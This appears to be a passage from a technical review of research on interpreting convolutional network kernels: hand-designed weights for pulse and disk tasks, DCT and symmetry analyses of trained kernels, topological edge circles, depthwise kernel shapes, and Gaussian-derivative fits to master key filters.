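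### Bright and dark pulses together

For a dark pulse on a bright background, the peaks swap sides. The fixed dip is now in the left half, where the output weights are zero, and the peak that varies with contrast is in the right half, where they are nonzero. With the weights above, the estimate for a dark pulse of half-width 2 is 7 at a contrast of 0.4 and 11 at a contrast of 0.8, although no half-width on this strip can exceed 6. No other weights can work for both bright and dark pulses, because the bright pulses alone determine the weights.

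The measured errors fit this account. They are root-mean-square errors in pixels, and always answering with the average half-width would give about 3.7.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Bright pulses only | Bright and dark pulses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 1.51 |
| 5/255 | 0.79 | 1.61 |
| 10/255 | 1.07 | 1.73 |

Removing the noise halves the error for bright pulses but barely reduces it for the mixture, where the network often outputs the average width regardless of the true width. Some of the remaining error of 0.54 is unavoidable because a strip of 32 pixels has fewer than 16 possible pulse positions, so slightly different half-widths produce the same strip. This accounts for an error of about 0.3.

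One remedy is to add a second convolutional layer that negates the signal and adds the same small bias again. In the example, this turns the background value of 0.1 into 0, the upward peak of 0.5 into −0.4, and the dip into 0.1. A second ReLU removes the negative values, leaving a single bump of height 0.1 at one edge of the pulse. The bump is on the right for a bright pulse and on the left for a dark one, so the output weights now form a V around the centre. With weights equal to 5 times the distance from the centre, the network correctly estimates 2 for both kinds of pulse.

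The other remedy keeps a single layer but replaces the ReLU with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is flat at both ends. Dagès and colleagues use a version made of straight lines, which is 0 below $-\tau$, 1 above $\tau$, and slopes in between. Suppose $\tau$ is 2, the bias is −3 and the kernel is −30, 0, 30. The background then gives −3 and the downward peak gives a lower value, so both become 0. Even at the minimum contrast of 0.2, the upward peak gives 6 − 3 = 3, which becomes 1. Again a single bump of fixed height remains, and V-shaped output weights can locate it. The bias is essential because without it, bright and dark pulses would produce exactly opposite deviations from the background value, and a weighted sum could give both the same answer only by ignoring the width.

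In two studies of small networks, the shape of the nonlinearity mattered, but which shape was useful depended on the task. Dagès and colleagues conclude that flat regions in the nonlinearity make a small network insensitive to brightness, and they suggest that functions with more of them, perhaps even a sine wave, might work better than ReLU in general. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, later trained minimal convolutional networks to predict the next step of the Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. None of their 16 minimal networks with ReLUs learned the rule, while a network with an adjustable quadratic function learned it in all 128 runs. A quadratic has no flat regions, but it can rise and then fall, as the rule requires, because cells die with too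 few live neighbours or too many.

### From pulses to disks

Dagès and colleagues repeated the exercise with 32×32-pixel images, each showing a centred disk, again using a network with one convolutional layer. A similar task arises in astronomy, where researchers have measured the sun's disk in nearly centred images using a modified VGG with ten convolutional layers and three fully connected ones.

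With one filter and only bright disks, the error was 0.68 pixels. This was lower than for pulses at the same noise level because an image has many more pixels over which the noise can cancel out. The trained filter detected edges in one slanting direction. Along a line through the centre in that direction, the output weights followed nearly the same pattern as for pulses. Within roughly 45 degrees of the line, points equally far from the centre had similar weights. So the network finds the edge of the disk along one direction and averages over an arc of about a quarter of the circumference to reduce the effect of noise.

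This explanation does not account for all the weights. On the opposite side of the image, where the theory for pulses predicts zeros, the output weights formed faint rings of alternating sign. Dagès and colleagues say they do not fully understand these rings, but guess that the rings compensate for the coarse pixel grid.

They also tried adding filters to the same layer:

| Filters | Error, bright disks only | Error, bright and dark disks |
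|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 1.77 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 1.75 |

More filters helped with the mixed disks, but going from 4 to 16 made almost no difference. For a fixed pair of brightness values, the estimate rose roughly in a straight line with the radius. But the slope changed with the brightness, so the estimates were poor over the test set as a whole.

The larger networks were also much harder to explain, and the method that had worked for one filter failed with sixteen in a single layer. In the 16-filter network trained on mixed disks, the edge filters clustered around two perpendicular directions instead of spreading evenly, even though a disk looks the same from every direction. Other filters computed weak averages, with output weights arranged in concentric rings, and Dagès and colleagues could not work out what these contributed. For the single-filter network trained on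 mixed disks, they offer an explanation based on the length of the perimeter but write that they "do not entirely believe" it.

### What the derivation depends on

The result for pulses holds under what Dagès and colleagues call "mild assumptions": the signal is continuous, without noise or blur, the filter is very narrow compared with the strip, and the output weights do not swing up and down from one pixel to the next. Trained weights do swing somewhat, and Dagès and colleagues suspect this helps the network handle the limited number of pulse positions. If so, the last assumption excludes part of what the network learned.

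The derivation also started from complete knowledge of the task. Dagès and colleagues knew what a pulse was, which of its features should not affect the answer, and what a correct estimate would be. Nobody can specify the task of telling a husky from a wolf that completely. Derivative kernels also occur in large trained networks, but each is only one of hundreds of kernels in its filter. Dagès and colleagues call it unreasonable to expect a full account of every weight in a complex network used on real problems.

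The derivation shows what a working set of weights must look like, but not that training will find one. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) set all 25 weights of a small convolutional network by hand so that it predicted the game's next step perfectly. Their work predates the claim by Dagès and colleagues that, to their knowledge, nobody had designed every weight of a network before. But when Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks of the same design from random weights, only about 4.7% learned the rule. In the pulse study, training did arrive at something close to the hand design, and this agreement supports the study's claim to be new better than the hand design does.

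For some artificial tasks, mathematicians can prove that training finds the right weights. *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN* (2017) does so for a network with one filter, a ReLU and an output layer, when the inputs are random numbers and the correct answers come from another network of the same form. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, go further and give equations for how a one-filter network approaches the filter it is supposed to recover, although they use a smooth nonlinearity and add up the results instead of learning output weights. In both cases the correct weights are known from the start, but for the pulses Dagès and colleagues had to work them out.

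### Later attempts

Most of the later studies closest to the pulse study avoid having to decipher trained weights. In *Analytical Calculation of Weights Convolutional Neural Network*, Geidarov (2025) uses formulas to compute every weight of a digit-reading network from ten sample images, one for each digit. Each first-layer kernel is a rescaled 5×5 patch from the edge of a pen stroke, so its origin is clear. Without any training, the network recognises just over half of 1,000 test digits.

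Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, also start from weights with a known meaning and then train the network on real images. Their starting weights implement a procedure for measuring the statistics of a texture. Ordinary training would move the weights until they had no clear relation to this procedure, so Zhang and colleagues limit how far the weights can move. The trained network therefore approximately keeps its original interpretation. This approach assumes that good weights exist near the starting ones.

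Experiments with language models show that designed weights are much easier to read than trained ones. Researchers at MIT had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write the weights of a fully connected network that plays a miniature version of the arcade game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were not zero. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a follow-up to the MIT work, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked two language models, working separately and without running the network, to translate it into ordinary code. Both versions chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Goworek and colleagues then trained networks in the usual way on three new games. From those weights, Astra could tell where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked.

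A less demanding approach is to explain trained weights one at a time, without deriving their values. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) does this for language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. An automatic procedure writes a short description of when a weight matters. It then tests the description on new text by removing the weight and checking whether performance drops where the weight should matter and stays the same elsewhere.

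## The shapes that trained kernels take

VGG16 contains 1,634,496 kernels, far too many to explain weight by weight as in the one-filter pulse network, but researchers can look for shapes that many kernels share. One way is to treat each 3×3 kernel as a point in a nine-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each weight. Multiplying a kernel by a positive number moves its point along a line from the origin, so the point's direction gives the kernel's shape. Before training, the weights are random and the points are spread about equally in all directions, but after training they are much denser in some directions than in others.

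### Nine patterns for a 3×3 kernel

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) provides a set of axes for describing these directions, ordered from coarse patterns to fine ones. The JPEG image format uses the DCT on 8×8-pixel blocks because coarse patterns hold most of the energy in photographs.

For a row of three pixels, the DCT has three patterns: (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1). Apart from their scale, they are samples of a cosine wave that completes no cycle, half a cycle and one full cycle across the row. Multiplying one pattern for the horizontal direction by one for the vertical direction gives a 3×3 pattern, and there are nine such combinations. The three coarsest are the sum component and the two gradient components:

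```
 sum            left-right      up-down

 1  1  1        1  0 -1         1  1  1
 1  1  1        1  0 -1         0  0  0
 1  1  1        1  0 -1        -1 -1 -1
```

The edge kernel from the first worked example is the left-right pattern with its signs reversed. The other six patterns are finer. Two of them respond to lines, and the finest has 4 in the centre, −2 on each of its four sides and 1 in the corners.

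A kernel's energy is the sum of its squared weights. Because the nine patterns are perpendicular to one another, this energy divides exactly among them. The energy of a kernel $K$ in a pattern $P$ is

$$E_P=\frac{\left(\sum_{x,y}K(x,y)\,P(x,y)\right)^2}{\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)^2}$$

### Even and odd parts

A coarser division has only two parts. The even part of a kernel stays the same under flips and quarter turns, and the odd part is the remainder. Frija-Altarac and Toews define the even part as the average over all eight ways of flipping and turning the kernel. With $x$ and $y$ measured from the centre,

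$$f_e(x,y)=\frac18\sum_{s,t\in\{-1,1\}}\big[f(sx,ty)+f(ty,sx)\big],\qquad f_o=f-f_e$$

For a 3×3 kernel, this means replacing each corner by the average of the four corners, replacing each of the four weights beside the centre by their average, and leaving the centre alone. Frija-Altarac gives this example in a master's thesis supervised by Toews:

```
 kernel            even part             odd part

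-2   2  -1        -1    1.5  -1         -1    0.5   0
 1  -1   3         1.5  -1    1.5       -0.5  0     1.5
-1   0   0        -1    1.5  -1          0   -1.5   1
```

The corners −2, −1, −1 and 0 average −1, and the weights 2, 1, 3 and 0 average 1.5. The kernel's energy is 21, with 14 in the even part and 7, or one third, in the odd part.

The DCT gives more detail about the same kernel. Its nine weights add up to 1, so the sum component has an energy of 1²/9, or about 0.11. The left column adds up to −2 and the right column to 2, so the left-right component has an energy of (−4)²/6, or about 2.67. The top and bottom rows both add up to −1, so the up-down component is zero. Together, the three coarsest components hold only 13% of the energy, while the finest pattern holds 53%, a distribution that is rare in trained kernels.

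"Odd" has a broader meaning here than it does for ordinary functions, where it means that a flip reverses the sign. A kernel whose three rows are filled with −1, 2 and −1 respectively responds to horizontal lines and looks the same in a mirror. Yet half of its energy is odd, because a quarter turn makes it respond to vertical lines instead.

On average, the odd part of a random kernel is larger than the even part. The even part of a 3×3 kernel has three free numbers (corner, side and centre), which leaves six for the odd part. If the nine weights are independent and equally variable, the expected odd share is therefore 6/9, or two-thirds. For normally distributed weights, Frija-Altarac derives that this share follows a Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 1.5. The expected odd share rises with kernel size, reaching about 80% for a 7×7 kernel, which has 10 free numbers in its even part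 and 39 in its odd part.

### Where the energy is after training

Frija-Altarac and Toews calculated the energy in each DCT component for all 3×3 kernels in VGG16 and ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. On average, the sum and the two gradient components held 79% of the energy in VGG16 and 62% in ResNet50. Random weights would give 3/9, or 33%. These three components were prominent in layers throughout both networks.

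The result does not depend on choosing these axes in advance. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, without assuming any particular patterns. Frija-Altarac and Toews cite such an analysis of VGG16's kernels, in which the leading components resembled the sum and the two gradients. The leading components of small patches of photographs also resembled them, which suggests that the kernels reflect the statistics of the images.

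The remaining energy is not negligible, especially in ResNet50, where it is 38%. Measuring how much the network depends on it requires retraining with fewer patterns.

### A circle of edges

Energy shares do not show how the points are arranged. Kernels with all their energy in the two gradient components might detect edges in only two directions, or in every direction. In *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) studied the arrangement using topology, the branch of mathematics that describes shapes by features such as loops and holes.

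To prepare the kernels, they first subtracted the average weight from each one, which removes the sum component, and scaled them all to a standard size. They then kept only the kernels in dense regions, measuring density by the distance from each kernel to, for example, its 200th nearest neighbour. In one experiment, this reduced 6,400 kernels to 1,920.

Gabrielsson and Carlsson used two methods to look for loops. The first, Mapper, sorts the points into overlapping bins, groups similar points within each bin, and links any groups that share a point. The resulting graph shows the rough shape of the cloud. The second, persistent homology, can be pictured as growing a ball around every point. As the balls merge, they may form a ring around a hole, which closes when the balls grow larger still. A hole that persists over a wide range of ball sizes is evidence of a real loop, while a brief one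 is probably noise.

The 6,400 kernels came from the first layers of 100 small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both methods showed one clear loop. The kernels along it are edge detectors whose orientation gradually rotates through every direction. Carlsson and others had found the same "primary circle" ten years earlier in small patches of photographs.

The two gradient components are enough to produce such a circle. If $G_x$ and $G_y$ are the left-right and up-down patterns, then

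$$K(\theta)=\cos\theta\;G_x+\sin\theta\;G_y$$

is an edge detector whose direction is set by the angle $\theta$. At 45°, apart from its scale, it has the rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2), which detect a diagonal edge. All these kernels have the same energy, so as $\theta$ runs from 0° to 360°, their points trace out a circle. The gradient energy in the dense regions is therefore spread over all directions.

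In VGG16, Gabrielsson and Carlsson found that the primary circle was the main structure in layers 2 to 12. Layer 1 had too few kernels to analyse, and layer 13 had a different main structure. Several of the deeper layers also contained shapes not found in the earlier study of photographs.

Small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, gave less regular results. With colour images, the circle appeared in the first layer after 300 training steps, broke up by step 500 and reappeared by step 1,500. When Gabrielsson and Carlsson converted the images to grey, the first layer of the fully trained networks had five clusters and no significant circle, although the second layer had one. When they removed max pooling from a one-layer network, they found a second circle, stronger than the primary one, that combined edges, lines and more complicated patterns.

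Their preparation of the data favours edge detectors. Subtracting the average from a nearly uniform kernel leaves values close to zero, and the scaling step then enlarges the small irregularities that remain. For most of VGG16's layers, they also discarded the 70% of kernels in the less dense regions. The circle therefore describes the most common shapes after the average is subtracted, and gives little information about the other kernels.

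### Does the circle help a network generalise?

Gabrielsson and Carlsson trained over a thousand networks in all, and argue that a simple topological structure indicates that a network will do well on unseen data. They tested this by training networks on MNIST and then using them on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They trained three versions, each three times:

| First layer | Accuracy on house numbers |
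|---|---|
| Fixed to evenly spaced kernels from the primary circle | 28% |
| Fixed to random kernels | 12% |
| Trained normally | 11% |

Guessing among ten digits would give roughly 10%, so only the network with the fixed circle had learned much that carried over. But the weights in these fixed kernels also add up to zero, so the kernels ignore uniform brightness. House numbers vary in brightness and contrast far more than handwritten digits do, so this property might explain the gain even without a full circle.

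The other evidence is weaker. Networks trained on SVHN reached 54% accuracy on MNIST, and their circle had a longer lifetime in persistent homology than that of networks trained on MNIST (1.27 against 1.10), but this compares only two datasets. Gabrielsson and Carlsson also report that test accuracy and the circle's lifetime are correlated, but they measured both during training. Many properties of a network change as it trains, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other.

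However, giving the network the outputs of 64 fixed edge kernels along with the original pixels made training about twice as fast on MNIST and 3.5 times as fast on SVHN.

### Ten shapes in depthwise kernels

Kernels from the deeper layers of ordinary networks usually look like noise, even though their energy is concentrated in a few components. Depthwise kernels, which each filter a single channel, look much more orderly. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, displayed random samples of both kinds and saw no recognisable structure in the kernels of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, but clear, repeating shapes in the depthwise kernels at every depth.

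To sort these shapes, they collected more than a million kernels of each of two sizes, 7×7 and 5×5, from networks trained on ImageNet. Like Gabrielsson and Carlsson, they subtracted each kernel's average and scaled its values to a standard overall magnitude. For each kernel size, they then trained an autoencoder, a network that is trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Each autoencoder compressed a kernel to a single number between 0 and 1.

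After training, they fed 500 evenly spaced numbers into the half of the autoencoder that does the reconstruction. The result was a continuous series of kernel shapes, which they divided into ten types by eye:

- On-centre kernels have a positive middle and a negative surround, and off-centre kernels are the reverse. Both resemble a difference of Gaussians, which is a narrow bell-shaped bump minus a wider one.
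- Four types resemble first derivatives of that function. They respond to edges, two of them horizontally and two vertically, with opposite signs in each pair.
- Two types resemble second derivatives, with a stripe between two stripes of the opposite sign.
- Two types are crosses, one positive and one negative. The sum of a horizontal and a vertical Gaussian ridge comes close to this shape, but the trained crosses are stronger in the middle.

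Neuroscientists have long used differences of Gaussians and their derivatives to model how cells in the visual system respond to light.

Babaiee and colleagues then compared every kernel with 10,000 reconstructed shapes. They counted a 7×7 kernel as matched if its cosine similarity to the nearest shape was above 0.7. This is a fairly loose test, because at a similarity of 0.7 the shape accounts for about half (0.7²) of the kernel's energy after the average is subtracted. The limit for 5×5 kernels was stricter, requiring the shape to account for about 64% of that energy.

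| Network (7×7 kernels, trained on standard ImageNet) | Top-1 accuracy | Kernels matched |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2, tiny | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2, huge | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 82.1% | 95.2% |
| HorNet, tiny | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| MogaNet, small | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| ConvMixer | 80.1% | 56.6% |

The share of matched kernels ranged from about 50% to 87% across the networks with 5×5 kernels. Babaiee and colleagues write that more accurate networks generally have more matched kernels, but the table gives only mixed support. The huge ConvNeXt V2 is more accurate than the tiny one but has a smaller share of matched kernels. Training on a larger version of ImageNet raised the huge network's share to 92.4%, but lowered the share for the tiny version of the original ConvNeXt from 95.2% to 87.6%.

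In the tiny ConvNeXt V2, which has 18 depthwise layers, on-centre and off-centre kernels dominate the early layers. These types and the first derivatives become less common in later layers, while crosses increase until they make up almost all the kernels in the last layer. Second derivatives are the rarest type overall. In EfficientNet-B4, which has 5×5 kernels, crosses are much rarer, and many kernels in the first layer fit none of the types. The proportions are usually similar across sizes of the same design, so the design seems to affect them more than the size does.

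The autoencoder worked poorly on 3×3 kernels, so Babaiee and colleagues clustered the kernels of MobileNetV3 with k-means, a standard method that assigns points to a chosen number of groups. With ten groups, they again found on-centre, off-centre and edge-like shapes.

### What produces these shapes

The shapes develop gradually. When Babaiee and colleagues followed a ConvMixer through 50 passes over ImageNet, on-centre kernels appeared first. No clear shapes emerged when they trained the same design on CIFAR-10, or on only ten ImageNet classes while deliberately letting it memorise the images. They suggest that the shapes depend on learning from varied images, though it is hard to tell whether the small datasets or the memorisation kept the shapes from forming.

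They also started a ConvMixer with these shapes already in place. After 50 passes through the training data, it reached 69.0% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for a normal start, and 96% of its kernels matched one of the types, compared with 57%. The layers kept nearly the same mix of shapes throughout training, so the higher match rate mostly reflects the starting weights. They ran the experiment only once and did not try to tune the mix.

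Some results remain unexplained. One layer of the tiny HorNet has almost no recognisable kernels, although the layers on either side have many. Many networks with 5×5 kernels also have one or two layers full of kernels with a solid square in one corner. Two new training runs of EfficientNet-B4 from different random weights produced the same pattern, so it does not depend on one particular set of starting weights.

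### Symmetry of the average kernel

On-centre kernels, off-centre kernels and crosses are all even, so the growing number of crosses makes the last layers of ConvNeXt V2 very symmetric. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, looked for symmetry in ordinary convolutional layers. They averaged all the kernels in a layer into one and measured how much that average kernel changed under flips and turns. Their score is

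$$S(K)=1-\frac{1}{14}\sum_T\lVert T(\hat K)-\hat K\rVert$$

where $\hat K$ is the kernel scaled to an energy of 1, and $T$ runs over the seven flips and turns that can change a square. The double bars stand for the square root of the energy. A uniform kernel scores 1, the edge kernel from the first worked example scores about 0.31, and the one-third-odd kernel above scores about 0.57.

In VGG16 and InceptionV3, a later relative of InceptionV1, the first layer scored lower than the rest. The score tended to rise with depth, most clearly in VGG networks. An untrained VGG16 did not have this symmetry, so training must produce it. Networks trained to classify photographs of objects and scenes scored consistently high, but a VGG16 trained to count heads did not, so the symmetry depends on the task.

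Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that symmetry suits tasks in which rotating the image does not change the answer, such as recognising dogs. Reading letters is different because rotation can turn one letter into another. The researchers also noticed that randomly mirroring the training images increased the symmetry and drastically shrinking the network reduced it.

An average kernel can be perfectly symmetric even if none of the kernels behind it are. For example, one edge kernel has columns −1, 0 and 1, and its mirror image has columns 1, 0 and −1. If 0.1 is added to every weight in both, more than 98% of each kernel's energy is still odd. But when the two are averaged, the edges cancel and every weight is 0.1, so the average scores 1. A high score therefore shows that the layer favours no direction overall, but it doesn't show whether individual kernels detect edges.

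### Uneven padding

ResNet-18 did not follow the pattern seen in VGG16. Its score fell sharply at certain layers, mostly those with a stride of 2. Zero padding caused these drops.

A row of six pixels with one zero added at each end has eight positions. A kernel three pixels wide, moving two at a time, covers positions 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7, so it never reaches the zero at position 8. Only the left column of the kernel therefore ever falls on the padding at the sides, and the same imbalance affects the top and bottom rows. With seven pixels, the kernel would also cover positions 7–9 and reach both zeros. The division in the formula for output width has to be rounded down for six pixels but not for seven.

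Standard ImageNet networks receive 224×224-pixel images, but a 3×3 layer with a stride of 2 uses its padding evenly only when the dimensions are odd. The weights adapt to this imbalance during training and become lopsided. VGG networks avoid the problem because they shrink the channels by max pooling, which has no weights. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues had already reported in *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks* (2021) that such arithmetic details can leave artefacts in a network's channels and affect the weights it learns.

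Several changes restore the symmetry, including training on images of 225×225 pixels and using partial convolution, which does not treat the padding as image content. Alsallakh and colleagues conclude that the lopsidedness carries no information about the images, because it disappears when the padding is even. Uneven padding might also explain the corner squares in 5×5 kernels. Babaiee and colleagues found these squares in layers at the start of a block, where networks often reduce the image size, but they suspected that the kernel's small size was the cause and did not test padding.

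To see whether the asymmetry matters in practice, Alsallakh and colleagues used a network that labels every pixel of an image with the kind of object it belongs to, a task called semantic segmentation. The network was built on ResNet50. They compared a published version that used zero padding with one they retrained using partial convolution. Mirroring or shifting the image should mirror or shift the labels in the same way, and they counted how many pixels kept the right label:

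| | Zero padding | Partial convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Labels consistent after mirroring | 91.42% | 93.61% |
| Labels consistent after shifting | 95.42% | 98.06% |
| Overlap with the correct regions (mean IoU) | 60.5% | 60.7% |

The retrained network was more consistent, though hardly more accurate. Both versions were trained on mirrored and cropped images, so that training did not account for the difference. The change of padding affected the borders of every image as well as the symmetry of the kernels, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the kernels.

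### Single kernels at different depths

Frija-Altarac measured the odd share of each kernel's energy individually, which avoids the cancellation that averaging causes. The thesis classes a kernel as even if at most 25% of its energy is odd, odd if at least 75% is, and mixed otherwise. Under the Beta distribution for random weights, about 3% of kernels would be even, 40% odd and 57% mixed.

After training on ImageNet, VGG16 and ResNet50 had mostly odd kernels in their early layers and mostly even ones in their deeper layers. The shift towards even kernels is the more striking finding, because random kernels are rarely even. It also agrees with the rising scores for average kernels in VGG16, so cancellation is not the only reason for those scores.

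These figures cover only about 1% of the kernels. In each layer, Frija-Altarac kept the 10% of filters with the most energy, and within them the 10% of kernels with the most energy, assuming that small weights contribute little to the result. But when a filter sums over 512 channels, many small kernels can add up to a large effect, and the measurements do not show whether the excluded kernels follow the same trend.

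The thesis also compares the kernels within each filter. In the first layer, if a filter's three kernels are edge detectors, they usually point the same way, so the filter responds to edges in brightness. Other filters are mostly even and respond to patches of colour. In deeper layers, the edge directions within a filter tend to fall along a single line, with some kernels pointing one way and others the opposite way, so they would lie near two opposite points on the circle of edges.

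In the last layers, the strongest filters nearly all share the same vertical direction. This fits the absence of the primary circle from VGG16's layer 13, since a full circle needs edges in every direction. Frija-Altarac links the result to earlier work by other researchers on "weight banding". They trained a network on images rotated by 90 degrees and found that the bands in its weights rotated too, so the direction depends on the training images.

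Edge directions are also related from one layer to the next. In VGG16, kernels tend to have the same direction as the filter that produced their input channel, or the opposite direction, and are less often at right angles to it. Random weights show no such pattern. Frija-Altarac measured this only in VGG16 because its 3×3 layers follow one another directly, while ResNet50's filters are not always connected this way.

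## How few kernel shapes a network needs

The sum and the two gradient components hold most of the energy in the 3×3 kernels of VGG16 and ResNet50, but a network may still need the weaker components. Several groups have tested this by limiting kernels to a few fixed patterns or shapes and measuring how accurate the network remains.

### Building kernels from fewer patterns

Frija-Altarac and Toews built a convolutional layer that learns coefficients for the DCT patterns instead of learning a kernel's nine weights. The layer makes each kernel by multiplying the patterns by their coefficients and adding them up. With all nine patterns, it can make any 3×3 kernel and works exactly like an ordinary layer. If it uses only three, every kernel is a mixture of the sum and the two gradients.

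They trained VGG16 and ResNet20, a smaller relative of ResNet50, this way from random weights. The task was to sort the small colour photographs in CIFAR-100 into 100 categories, where random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Patterns available | VGG16 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 32.5% | 43.0% |
| Sum and two gradients | 66.6% | 62.8% |
| Four coarsest | 68.2% | 64.1% |
| Six coarsest | 71.6% | 66.8% |
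| Eight coarsest | 72.9% | 67.6% |
| All nine | 73.0% | 68.1% |

With the sum alone, every kernel is a blur with no preferred direction, yet VGG16 still labels almost a third of the photographs correctly. Adding the two gradients doubles its accuracy. The next large gain, 3.4 percentage points, comes when the two patterns that respond to lines are added, raising the total from four to six. Adding the finest pattern makes no measurable difference.

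The three-pattern VGG16 misclassifies 33.4% of photographs, compared with 27.0% for the full network, which is nearly a quarter more mistakes. Frija-Altarac and Toews describe this result as 91% of baseline accuracy (66.6% divided by 73.0%), which makes the loss sound small. However, they used the training settings that worked best for the full network, so the restricted networks might do slightly better with their own settings.

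### Removing the coarse patterns instead

It would also be wrong to conclude that the three coarse patterns supply 91% of the accuracy and the other six supply 9%. Frija-Altarac's thesis includes the opposite experiment, in which VGG16 had to learn CIFAR-100 without the coarse patterns:

| Patterns removed | VGG16 |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Sum | 65.7% |
| Sum and two gradients | 53.5% |
| Four coarsest | 48.4% |
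| Six coarsest | 30.6% |
| Eight coarsest | 2.7% |

The six finer patterns on their own reach 53.5%, or 73% of baseline. The two groups' percentages of baseline add up to 164% because each group can perform much of the other's function, so neither percentage measures how much a group contributes when both are present.

The coarse patterns are still more useful. Removing three of them lowers accuracy by 19.5 points, while removing the six others lowers it by 6.4. The difference is greatest when the network has only one pattern: the sum alone gives 32.5%, and the finest pattern alone gives 2.7%.

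### Trimming networks that are already trained

For ImageNet, Frija-Altarac and Toews deleted the finer components from every 3×3 kernel in trained versions of VGG16 and ResNet50. Accuracy fell sharply. They then trained the remaining coefficients for eight more passes through the data, and accuracy recovered mostly in the first pass. With three components, both networks ended above 92% of their original accuracy. (The paper gives 94% for ResNet50 and 92% for VGG16, but the thesis reverses these figures.) For a network that began at 75% accuracy, 92% of baseline would be 69%, so its error rate would rise from 25% to 31%.

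The drop in performance before retraining shows that the trained networks were using the fine components. Retraining changed the coefficients and recovered most of the lost performance. A description using only three coarse components therefore fits a network that could do nearly the same job, but it leaves out part of how the original network does it.

### Eight master key filters

Three patterns still allow an endless variety of kernels, because a layer can mix them in any proportion. A stricter test is to limit the network to a short list of fixed shapes. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, proposed that depthwise kernels tend towards one general set of shapes, whatever the dataset, network design or layer depth. They copied kernels from networks trained on one dataset into networks that learned another, and kept the copied kernels unchanged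 during training. These kernels worked well, especially when they came from larger and more accurate networks. This went against the common expectation that kernels in deep layers specialise in particular classes.

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), then reduced the set to eight shapes. Lindeberg and colleagues describe how the search worked. The candidate shapes came from an autoencoder, as in the earlier clustering study. The researchers then replaced every depthwise kernel in the tiny ConvNeXt V2 with its closest match of the form

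$$a\,f+b$$

where $f$ is a candidate shape, $a$ is a number that scales it, and $b$ is a number added to all 49 weights. They removed the candidate whose loss changed accuracy least, and repeated this until further removals did serious damage. Accuracy stayed stable down to eight candidates.

Scaling the eight shapes by $a$ and adding a constant $b$ gives more than eight different kernels. Because $a$ can be negative, one shape can serve as both an on-centre and an off-centre kernel. Adding $b$ to every weight adds a multiple of the sum component, so each replacement kernel is a mixture of one of the eight shapes and a uniform average.

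### Gaussian smoothing and its derivatives

Lindeberg and colleagues asked whether simple formulas could describe the eight shapes. They took the formulas from scale-space theory, which studies how an image changes as it becomes more and more blurred. The theory's basic operation is Gaussian smoothing, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve:

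$$g(x,y;\sigma)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\exp\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are distances from the centre, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve in pixels. The function's horizontal derivative is $-\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\,g(x,y;\sigma)$. As a kernel, it measures how quickly the smoothed image changes from left to right, so it detects edges while suppressing some fine noise.

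Theorists had already derived Gaussian kernels and their derivatives from general requirements for the first layer of a visual system, but not for deeper layers, so finding these shapes there would be new.

The learned shapes are so narrow that sampling the bell curve at whole pixels would be inaccurate. Lindeberg and colleagues instead used a version of the Gaussian made for pixel grids. With $\sigma=0.6$, close to the width they fitted to the smoothing filter, one row of weights is

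```
 0.01   0.13   0.72   0.13   0.01
```

Multiplying this row by the same weights arranged in a column gives the two-dimensional kernel. Its centre weight is 0.72², or about 0.52, so just over half of each output comes from the original pixel, and the blur is slight.

Subtracting this row from a copy shifted by one pixel gives a derivative kernel with the main weights 0.12, 0.59, −0.59 and −0.12. Its midpoint lies between two pixels, which makes it off-centre by half a pixel. Differences like this one account for half of the eight filters:

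- Four filters are differences between neighbouring pixels after slight smoothing, each shifted half a pixel to the left, right, top or bottom.
- Two are differences across the centre, one horizontal and one vertical, with a wider $\sigma$ of about 1.
- One sharpens the image. It keeps the original pixel and subtracts some of the smoothed second derivatives, which increases the contrast between a pixel and its surroundings.
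- One is plain Gaussian smoothing.

The theory matches some filters well and others only roughly. For a derivative across the centre, it predicts that the variance of the weights' positions is twice as large along the direction of the derivative as across it, and the measured ratios are 2.08 and 2.05. The four off-centre filters should be shifted by 0.5 pixels, but their measured shifts range from 0.56 to 0.69. One of them should respond only to horizontal changes in brightness, yet it responds to vertical changes 29% as strongly. The learned filters also have small, irregular weights near their borders, where the formulas give almost zero.

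### Replacing the kernels with formulas

Lindeberg and colleagues tried six ways of choosing the widths. For each, they replaced all the depthwise kernels in the trained network with the closest scaled and shifted formulas, then tested the network on ImageNet without further training. The best method, which chose each width so that the formula's weights were as spread out as the filter's, reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with about 82.8% for the original network. The four methods that minimised the differences between individual weights reached only 61.0% to 63.8%, so copying the weights most closely did not preserve the most accuracy.

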